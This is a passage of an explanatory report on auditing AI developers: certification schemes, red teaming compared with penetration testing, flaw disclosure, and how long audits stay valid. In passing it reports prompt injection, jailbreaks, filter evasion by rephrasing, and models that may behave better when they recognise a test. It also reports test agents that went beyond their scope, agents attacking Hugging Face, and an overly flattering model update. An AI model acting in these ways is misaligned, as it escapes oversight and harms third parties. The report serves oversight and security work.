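In deepdelver's account, the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. It had also bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. These admissions are believable partly because they embarrass the author. A company in that position wants a document that will satisfy its customers, and a thorough auditor would only make it harder to get. Frontier developers can afford better auditors and attract more scrutiny, so the danger of unreliable certificates is probably greater among the many small companies that build products on their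 models.

### Certificates written for AI

ISO published a management standard for AI, ISO 42001, in December 2023. It works much like ISO 27001. An organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its AI systems might affect people, and keep track of data and suppliers. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so a developer could identify a serious risk, accept it, record the decision properly and still conform.

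ISO 42006, which followed ISO 42001 in July 2025, adds to the general requirements for certification bodies, for instance on what an audit team has to know about AI. Accreditation bodies can now use it to decide who is fit to certify against ISO 42001. Certificates issued before then, including Anthropic's first, rested on more general rules. ISO 42006 should make certificates more consistent, but the audits still examine a developer's management system and don't test its models.

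AIUC-1 is meant to add that test, at least for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025, aiming to combine a standard, audits and insurance. The company's founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025). The standard has more than 50 controls, covering matters such as security, reliability and harm to society.

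According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, the auditor reviews an AI agent's code, configuration and logs. AIUC separately tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. It repeats technical tests every quarter between annual audits, whereas a SOC 2 customer may wait a year for new evidence. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

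CFO Dive reported that the accounting firm KPMG had one of its own tools certified after more than 900 tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. By the 3/n rule, 900 independent trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 300 on similar prompts. Hostile prompts are harder than everyday ones, so the rate could be much lower in normal use, but not against a determined attacker.

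Zeltser, a security executive, has several reservations about AIUC-1. The standard does not define an AI agent, so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data to include. The company also picks its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. An ISO 42001 certifier, by contrast, answers to an outside accreditation body. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused insured losses, which gives them a reason to be strict.

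The founders have a point, since few auditors pay anything when they are wrong. But the incentive works only for harm the policy covers, up to its limit. It does little about harms that nobody can trace to the agent or that are large enough to bankrupt the insurer, which include some of the harms that worry people most about frontier models.

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC, the organisations behind SOC 2 and AIUC-1 respectively, announced a joint certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still being piloted, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. AICPA's involvement might supply some of the outside supervision that AIUC-1 has lacked. The term "business risk" suggests a focus on the buyer's concerns. A company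 that buys an agent mostly wants to know whether it will leak data or embarrass the firm, and may care less about harm to strangers.

SOC 2 is also changing. Its current criteria date from 2017. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that a draft published in October adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts, poisoned training data and automated decisions. AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors may use them earlier. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a second proposal, which would update the rules for how management describes its system.

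The AI additions are welcome but easy to overestimate. If points of focus remain optional, as they are now, a company could receive a clean opinion without following all of them. "Model monitoring" could also mean anything from checking that a chatbot is online to looking for signs that an agent is evading its controls, so customers will still have to check which controls the auditor tested.

### From guarding weights to checking promises

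The access-control requirements in SOC 2 and ISO 27001 apply to AI developers with few changes. Model weights are files, and companies have long restricted, logged and reviewed access to files. Accountants already understand the existing standards, and a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models, so evidence from the past six months is still informative. The main adjustments are to cover every copy of the weights, including those of unreleased models, and to consider theft by AI agents as well as by people.

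The same method can check whether a developer keeps its safety promises. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until its safety team has approved the test results. An auditor could compare the dates of each approval and release. There would be few enough releases to check them all, and a missing or late approval would be an exception that no one could dismiss as a matter of opinion. Developers under pressure to launch could easily break such a rule, and outsiders would currently have little chance of finding out.

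Evidence that the safety team approved the model does not show that the team was right to approve it. An auditor who checked only whether staff responded to alerts might have recorded OpenAI's June alert as properly handled, even though on-call staff let the evaluation continue. To see that the response was wrong, the auditor would have needed to understand what the agents were doing.

A developer could also pass every test of its access controls and still offer a dangerous model to the public. SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 set no limit on how much a model may help someone make a weapon, or on how often it may deceive its users. AIUC-1 does test behaviour, but only that of a particular agent in a particular product, and the underlying model may be available in many other products.

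Regulators could still make good use of these reports if they set the scope themselves. They could require a developer to include its research systems, have the auditor check every grant of access to the weights instead of a sample, and state which kinds of attacker the defences should withstand. They should also ask for the list of exceptions, since developers' websites generally show only the certification badge.

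## Is AI red teaming the same as penetration testing?

Penetration testers try to break into a system, which a SOC 2 examination does not involve. AI developers have a related practice called red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or product misbehave. Penetration testing methods apply almost unchanged to the software around a model. Red teamers who test the model's own behaviour can still borrow penetration testing's contracts and reporting habits, but their findings are harder to rank, fix and recheck.

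### A penetration test from contract to retest

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether an intruder could get from its office network to the servers that hold its unreleased models. It hires a security firm for three weeks. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on a scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack, and a senior manager signs a written authorization. Without that authorization, the work would be a crime in most countries.

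The person who signs the authorization for a test must also have the authority to grant it. In 2019 Iowa's state courts hired the firm Coalfire to test the security of their buildings, and sheriff's deputies arrested two of its employees inside a county courthouse at night. The men had a letter from the state, but the sheriff argued that the state could not permit a break-in at a county building. The men spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges more than four months later.

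The rules of engagement govern how the testers behave within the scope. They set the hours, rule out methods that might crash a live service, and name someone to phone if something breaks. They also define what counts as success. The developer in this example would not want outsiders copying its real model weights, so it might place a harmless marker file beside them and ask the testers to retrieve that.

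The testers begin with reconnaissance, collecting what an outsider could learn about the company, such as its internet addresses, the software it runs and what its employees reveal about their jobs. Then they look for weaknesses and try to get in. At first they may gain access to only one employee's ordinary account, which they use to search for a route to something more valuable.

In their report, the testers describe each weakness, explain how to reproduce it, rank it by severity and recommend a repair. After the developer makes the repairs, the testers try the same attacks again. This retest is usually quick because corrected software tends to respond to the same attack the same way every time.

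### Testing a bank against its likely attackers

A customer that chooses the scope of its own test may choose an easy test. Central banks have tried to prevent this with threat-led testing, which bases scenarios on intelligence about real attackers. The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU in 2018.

Specialists study which criminals or states are likely to attack a particular bank, and how they work. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the exercise. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, so that they can test the defences further in. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders together compare what the testers did with what the defenders noticed.

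The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes these tests compulsory for financial firms that authorities consider important enough, normally at least once every three years. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The firm must send the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. The authority confirms that the test met the legal requirements, so that authorities elsewhere in the EU can rely on the test. This confirmation covers how the firm ran the test, so a bank with serious weaknesses can still receive it.

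Threat-led testing would suit the protection of model weights well. Governments already know something about who wants to steal them, and RAND's five security levels describe attackers of increasing ability. A regulator could choose which level to test against, review the results and require fixes. But most AI developers have no regulator with a bank supervisor's powers, so for now the testing would have to be voluntary.

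The method helps less with misuse of the models themselves. Developers can base a scenario on fraud or hacking they have already seen on their services. For a danger that has not yet occurred, such as a beginner using a model to make a pathogen, testers have no record of real attackers to imitate and must invent an attacker.

### The same stages for a model

An AI red team might consist of chemists who question a model about toxins, contractors who try to provoke it into abusive replies, or another AI model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the automated form, in which an attacking model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model classifies each answer as safe or unsafe.

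| Stage | Penetration test | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of systems | Often any harm the model might cause |
| Permission | A document signed by the systems' owner | A contract for invited testers, terms of use for everyone else |
| Rules of engagement | Hours, forbidden methods, emergency contacts | Often informal |
| Reconnaissance | Addresses, software, staff | Published documents, known attacks, trial questions |
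| Attempted entry | Use of a flaw to gain access | Prompts, files or web pages that lead the model to break its rules |
| Report | Weaknesses ranked by severity | Examples of bad behaviour, often with a success rate |
| Repair | Usually a change to code or settings | Retraining, a filter or new instructions |
| Retest | The same attack again | The same attack many times, with variations |

AI red teaming and penetration testing differ in scope. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes red teaming by members of the public, the main aim of current AI red teaming seems to be a comprehensive view of a model's "harm surface". A security firm wouldn't promise to find every vulnerability in a bank's systems in three weeks. A red team with a similar budget will test some harms only lightly and others not at all, so its report ought to list the harms it tested.

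Rules of engagement matter more when the attacker is an AI agent. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes testing failures that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. One model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. A human tester who strayed that far would have broken a contract and probably the law. An agent doesn't sign a contract, so the developer has to enforce the scope of the test with technical barriers and have someone monitor those barriers.

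### A branch of cybersecurity, or something wider?

Two position papers from 2025 disagree about what AI red teaming should become. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that it is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, in which security testers imitate particular adversaries. The main reason it gives is that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it lies in the model or in the software around it. A team that tests only the model may therefore spend weeks on an elaborate prompt and overlook an unprotected database next to the model.

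The paper draws on an earlier review of 99 publications on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI publications reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning for weaknesses or attacking the conventional software. None of the cyber publications described an attack on an AI component. Publications are an imperfect guide to practice, because researchers write up what is new and commercial testers seldom publish. Still, such a clean split suggests that the two groups have learned little from each other.

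Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt explicit models of who is attacking and why, written rules of engagement, and a division of duties. The host company would define the scope, protect good-faith testers from legal action, and allow publication after a grace period. The testers would stay within the agreed scope and responsibly report what they found. Cyber red teams would also need to learn about data poisoning and other attacks specific to AI, and to consult virologists or psychologists when the harm lies outside computing.

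Some researchers object that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bounty programmes, since adopting cybersecurity's habits could give a young field the wrong structure. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. Their reply is persuasive for attacks by outsiders but weaker for models that act against their developers' intentions. The paper judged in 2025 that such models posed very little risk at the time, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than a year later. The paper's suggestion of treating such a model like a disloyal employee is a reasonable start, but security teams have far less experience with disloyal models than with disloyal people.

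Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also complain that current work looks too narrowly at the model, but they want to widen it much further. They trace red teaming to the war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy, and they regard it as a way to question a plan before anyone carries it out. Under their proposal, a red team would examine seven stages of an AI system's life, asking at inception whether the problem needs AI at all and at retirement what happens to the stored data and to users who still depend on the system.

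These are good questions, and a company that waits until it has a finished model to ask them will find most of the answers hard to act on. The narrower proposal is easier to use as an audit mechanism, though, because an outsider can check whether testers had a written scope and whether the company fixed the problems they found. Checking whether a planning meeting was properly sceptical is much harder. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that methods from cybersecurity "may not hold" for AI, because models behave probabilistically and their harms depend on the society around them.

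### An attack that works one time in fifty

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. *AVISE* (2026), a paper on evaluating the security of AI systems, cites research that found most security-testing frameworks for language models treat each run in isolation, although testers need to combine the results of many runs.

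Suppose a prompt gets a forbidden answer 2% of the time and the runs are independent. A tester who tries the prompt once has a 98% chance of missing the problem, while one who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it. If the developer then applies a fix that does nothing and the tester repeats the prompt 20 times, there is a 67% chance that all 20 runs will be clean and the fix will appear to have worked. By the 3/n rule, the tester needs about 150 clean runs to bring that risk below 5%.

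The arithmetic also makes published results hard to compare. One team might report this flaw as a 2% success rate because it counted single attempts, and another as 64% because it allowed 50 attempts per prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates measure a system's safety. A reader needs to know at least how many attempts the team made and who or what judged the answers.

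The inputs cause a second difficulty. A penetration tester can check all 65,535 of a server's numbered TCP ports, the channels through which programs exchange data, but nobody can check every sentence that someone might type. Conventional software can also usually keep the data it processes separate from the commands it executes. That separation is less clear in language, so a model asked to summarise an email may follow an instruction hidden in it, a weakness known as prompt injection.

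There is no agreed scale for the severity of AI flaws. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much it would damage the confidentiality and integrity of data and the availability of the system. A chatbot that explains how to poison someone damages none of these, so CVSS is of little use for rating that flaw. The seriousness of the chatbot's answer depends largely on how much it adds to what a web search would have turned up. Critics say research on breaking models' safety rules often omits this comparison.

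CVSS is itself less precise than its decimal scores imply. When Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 people to score vulnerabilities they had already scored in an earlier survey, 68% gave different severity ratings. An AI scale with vaguer categories would probably be less consistent unless it came with many worked examples.

The last difference is that a small code change can often fix a security flaw, while many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade on images altered to fool image-recognition systems, with little progress. A developer can add a filter that blocks a dangerous request, but users may get past it by rephrasing or translating the request. A stricter filter may stop them but also block questions from toxicology students. Retraining may change behaviour that earlier tests covered, so the team has to repeat those tests.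 Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

Cybersecurity also has a few problems with no general fix. One is Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, for which manufacturers block particular attacks and make the rest harder. Sinha and colleagues propose that AI testers record the general class of weakness separately from each instance, as security databases do. An auditor could then see when a developer had blocked one wording of an attack but left the general weakness unfixed.

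### When nobody gets in

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves only that this team did not find a way in with the time, skill and access it had. This is equally true of tests on banks and language models, although a model may also behave better because it recognises a test, which a firewall cannot do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results can depend on the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

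A failed attempt to find weaknesses can still be informative if the report describes the effort behind it. "We found no serious weaknesses" is nearly useless by itself. If the report adds that four experienced testers with access to the source code spent six weeks trying to reach the weights and failed, a reader can at least compare that effort with what a criminal gang or an intelligence service could put in.

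Two teams working separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has perhaps found half of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain unfound. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but obscure ones will escape both teams, so the true number is probably higher. The method would be hard to apply to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) until testers agree on when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw.

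### Flaws that strangers find

A penetration test involves only people whom the company has chosen. Anyone else who finds a flaw can use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately, allowing time for a repair and then publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. The wait protects users, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report indefinitely. If a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon can contact them all.

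A flaw that becomes public usually receives an identifier from a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In December 2021, a flaw became public in Log4j, a free component inside thousands of products. Its identifier, CVE-2021-44228, let companies and governments confirm that they were discussing the same problem. Its CVSS severity score was 10, the maximum.

Many companies pay bug bounties for reports of security flaws, and some also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not be doing security research in the legal sense, and may lose their account for breaking the terms of use. Sinha and colleagues note that leading AI companies' usage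 policies often give good-faith researchers no protection.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% had policies that mentioned AI flaws. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection. Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, and 17% accepted reports of false statements by a model.

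There is a case for leaving jailbreaks out of bug bounties, because new ones are easy to produce and a company that paid for each would spend a great deal without removing the underlying weakness. But Piao and colleagues found that most publicly reported AI incidents concern harmful content, while vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities. A company could accept reports about content and pay only for those that reveal a new class of problem.

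*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed three changes for general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned, for instance by letting a company subscribe to all reports tagged with its model's name.

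An earlier case shows why the third change might help. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers did not know where to send a report. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Most asked for little more than the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the person reporting used it through a website, another company's product or a direct software connection. FLARE-AI has six required fields and can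 send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases.

Reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it does not guarantee a repair. In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security told Newsweek about flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other systems. The software's makers had fixed the five flaws that the firm had made public, but had not yet fixed many of the dozens it had reported privately (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). The firm may have reported the private ones later, but the difference could also be because publicity speeds up repairs.

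### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities and rewards them. The agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and personnel. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

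Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with the models. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

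If that statement is right, the case is an unusually good example of the limits of a failed attack as evidence of security. If Cathedral had given up after those first days, its result would have looked like good news for Anthropic, even though the route through the business software would have stayed open. The case also supports the argument that attackers use whatever is easiest, since no one had to outwit a model.

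The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral broke them by not disclosing the full extent of its activity, and also accuses it of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Both had something to gain, since Cathedral sells security services to the American government and Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public.

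Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the *Washington Post*'s invitation. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). His judgement supports the finding but does not settle whether Cathedral obeyed the rules.

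Anthropic can permit attacks on its own systems, but it cannot normally give permission on behalf of the companies whose software it uses, much as permission from Iowa's courts did not satisfy a county sheriff. A safe harbour from Anthropic would not stop one of these suppliers from suing. 凤凰网 reports that Cathedral notified the suppliers whose flaws it had exploited, but telling them afterwards is different from asking first.

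Much of this dispute would have been easy to resolve in a threat-led test of a bank, where the control team follows the attack as it happens, the authority oversees the exercise, and both sides compare their records at the end. A bounty programme usually has no such oversight, and the company that receives an embarrassing report also decides whether the researcher broke the rules. AI developers could easily improve on this by stating in their rules whether suppliers' software is in scope and how far researchers may go once inside. Developers could also require a complete, time-stamped log of the attack and let an independent body compare it with the company's own log.

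## How long does an AI audit stay valid?

A penetration test describes a system as it was during the few weeks of testing, and the company may change the system the next day. The conclusions of other audits also hold only while what the auditor examined stays much the same, or while someone checks the changes. Aviation authorities control changes to an approved design, while security auditors mostly return at intervals. AI products change too often for an annual audit to be enough, and it is hard to tell which changes matter.

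### How an aircraft's approval stays true

A standard American airworthiness certificate has no expiry date. It remains in force as long as the owner maintains the aircraft, and makes any alterations, according to the rules. A small private aircraft needs an inspection every 12 months, and also every 100 flying hours if it carries passengers for hire. Airlines follow an FAA-approved maintenance programme, with frequent light checks and, every several years, a heavier check in which mechanics take much of the aircraft apart.

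Changes to the design need approval too. The federal rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* define a change as minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the applicant must show that the change and every area it affects comply with the regulations. A company other than the original manufacturer, such as one that turns passenger jets into freighters, applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers its modification. According to CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a change so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design again requires a new type certificate.

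A changed design must normally meet today's regulations, but the FAA can allow older versions if the change is not "significant". A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA also has to consider earlier changes, so that a manufacturer can't remake an aircraft in many small steps. These rules still let a design change a lot under one certificate, since the 737 MAX flew under an amended version of a certificate from the 1960s. The line between minor and major changes is also open to dispute. AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reports that when the FAA drafted guidance to clarify it, a trade association for makers of replacement parts complained that the draft added uncertainty.

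Sometimes the FAA learns that a design is unsafe even though it hasn't changed. If other aircraft of the same design are likely to have the fault, the agency issues an airworthiness directive, which may require inspections, repairs or operating limits. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator who has not complied commits a new violation with every flight. The directive applies even if the owner has modified the affected part, but anyone may propose a different remedy for the FAA to approve. If the FAA finds that a design correction is necessary, the manufacturer must develop one and make it available to all operators.

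### From annual visits to continuous monitoring

A SOC 2 Type II report with an observation period from January to June does not cover July. Companies often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since June, but no auditor has tested that statement. ISO 27001's annual surveillance visits cover only part of the system. AIUC-1 retests AI agents quarterly, which is more frequent than SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 visits.

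The US government asks more of its cloud suppliers through FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Suppliers used to scan for known vulnerabilities every month and ask permission before making significant changes. In June, FedRAMP (2026) declared monthly scanning insufficient. From 7 December 2026, suppliers must deal with vulnerabilities continually, according to how exposed and exploitable they are. Suppliers that still don't follow the new rules after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

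FedRAMP is also replacing its requirement that suppliers get permission for significant changes with a requirement to notify customers. *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), a FedRAMP blog post, describes the old requirement as one of the largest incentives for suppliers to build separate government versions of their services. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which becomes mandatory for existing suppliers in 2027, routine patches need no notice. After an "adaptive" change, which improves a service without creating significant new security risks, the supplier has 10 business days to tell its customers. For a "transformative" change, such as replacing the company that hosts the service, the supplier must give 30 business days' notice, confirm the change 10 business days ahead, and report again afterwards. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) also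 requires suppliers to report every three months on changes, plans and incidents.

Under these rules, adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal data to new services, whereas starting to train on federal data is transformative. That is sensible for a programme meant to protect government data, but a new model that is much better at hacking could also count as adaptive, and agencies might not hear about it until two weeks after it was added.

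### One developer's launches in 2026

Anthropic is easy to check because it keeps a dated public log, *Release notes*. The launches below come from the version that runs to 1 September.

| Date in 2026 | Launch | Days since previous launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 17 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
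| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 |

Suppose an auditor finished testing Anthropic's models on 31 January and the company could cite the result for a year. The newest model tested would have been Opus 4.5, released the previous November. By 1 September, when the result would still have been valid for five months, Anthropic had released ten models since the audit. More followed, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which Willison (2026) was writing about by 7 October. Anthropic's developer page *Claude Fable 5* now labels the June model "Legacy". Quarterly audits would have helped, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would each have had a successor before the next audit.

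*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. Anthropic's launches came every 35 days on average, partly because it sells several lines of models at once.

New weights are only one source of change. In July, Anthropic let Claude send emails and edit files through Microsoft 365, where it could previously only search and read. By November, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, American users could link their bank accounts. An audit of a chatbot that could only read documents would provide little evidence about either use. In February, OpenAI changed the style and tone of GPT-5.2 Instant without changing its name. OpenAI announced that update, but some providers have substituted weaker models at busy times without notice.

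How people use a model also changes. Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still directed its model closely. In November, it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A risk assessment based on the August attacks would have been out of date by then.

### Keeping a conclusion current

Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safeguards and how customers reach it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lose its full status until someone reviewed the change. Fable 5's certificate would also have to list Opus 4.8, which answers instead when filters detect a request about certain subjects, including hacking and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If Anthropic changed the model used for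 these requests, Fable 5 users would get different answers on some of the most dangerous subjects, even though Fable 5's own weights stayed the same.

Auditors should routinely state these conditions, since doing so takes little effort. Deciding how narrowly to write them is harder. A certificate for one exact version would have lapsed every few weeks in 2026, and customers might soon have stopped paying attention. A certificate for "Claude models" in general might never lapse. A developer might also postpone a safety repair to keep its certificate. FedRAMP avoids this by letting suppliers make emergency changes immediately and complete the notices and assessment afterwards, which would work for AI too.

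Another proposal is to start a review whenever a developer releases a model or has a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal auditors, describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. Only two of the eight gaps between launches in the table were longer than eight weeks, so a review that began on launch day would usually still have been running at the next launch. To finish before then, auditors would have to start earlier or examine less.

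A review at release comes too late for some risks, so a developer's first internal use of a model should also trigger one. The model that caused most of the damage to Hugging Face had not been released. Incidents are a useful trigger only if staff recognise them, and OpenAI let its tests continue for weeks after the first warning signs.

Automated monitoring is much faster, but it detects common failures better than rare ones. Suppose a program sends 1,000 fresh prompts a day to a product that mishandles 1% of them, and an update doubles the failure rate. After 1,200 prompts, or little more than a day, an auditor would expect about 24 failures instead of 12, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the original rate were 1 in 10,000, the same comparison would need 120,000 prompts, or four months, and the developer might have launched three more models by then. Sending more prompts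 each day would shorten the wait.

Monitoring is most reliable for the simpler task of detecting change. A program can compare digital fingerprints of the weights, filters and system prompts every hour and alert an auditor to any difference. Gomez and colleagues warn that continuous auditing is expensive to set up, collects a lot of sensitive data, and relies on tools that themselves need checking. Auditors also need to replace the tests regularly. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that frontier systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

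Brundage et al. and Gomez et al. would both audit different things at different frequencies. Evidence about who can stop a release stays useful for longer than evidence about how a model behaves, so an auditor might examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the live product continuously. This is the most practical arrangement, and it uses the annual audit for governance, where it works best.

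Even governance can change quickly, though. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new teams may not follow old procedures. They also cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach but had not fixed known vulnerabilities. A model therefore still needs testing even if the company's governance passes an audit.

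### A new wing and a retrained model

The proposals all depend on knowing which changes matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification. Aviation's distinction between minor and major changes works because engineers can usually tell what a change affects. A new wing changes the loads on the fuselage but doesn't affect the oxygen masks, so the old evidence about the masks still counts.

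Retraining can alter every weight in a model, and nobody can reliably trace which behaviours depend on which weights. So an auditor can't assume that a model retrained to write better code will give the same medical advice as before. Some audit results will probably still hold, but the auditor has to run tests to find out which.

The size of a change to a model is a poor guide to its effect. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o under its existing name, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Comparing weights isn't enough either, since safeguards also affect what a system can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and can carry out hacking tasks that Fable 5's filters block.

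Aviation's most useful test for AI is whether the assumptions behind the certificate still hold. A developer and its auditor could apply it like this:

| Change | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | Major: repeat tests for every risk in the original audit |
| Fewer safeguards | Fable 5 to Mythos 5 | Major for the risks those safeguards covered |
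| New power to act | Sending email | Major for tasks that use the new tool |
| Tone or layout | Shorter answers | Minor if a standard set of tests shows no appreciable effect |
| Urgent repair | A filter against a new attack | Make it at once and review it afterwards |

Every launch in Anthropic's 2026 sequence would count as major under this scheme. That would be a heavy load for an auditing workforce of a few hundred people, so much of the testing would have to be automated. A developer that found the process too slow could also release models less often.

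Auditors should compare each version with the last one they fully examined, as well as with its immediate predecessor. If ten successive updates each raised the rate of some failure by 5%, auditors might treat each one as minor, but together they would make the failure 63% more common.

Companies that retrain another developer's model for their own products are in much the same position as the firm that converts passenger jets. They could apply for something like a supplemental certificate, but they could reuse less of the evidence from the original audit than the jet converter can from the original certification, because retraining might have weakened any of the model's safeguards.

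### Grounding a model

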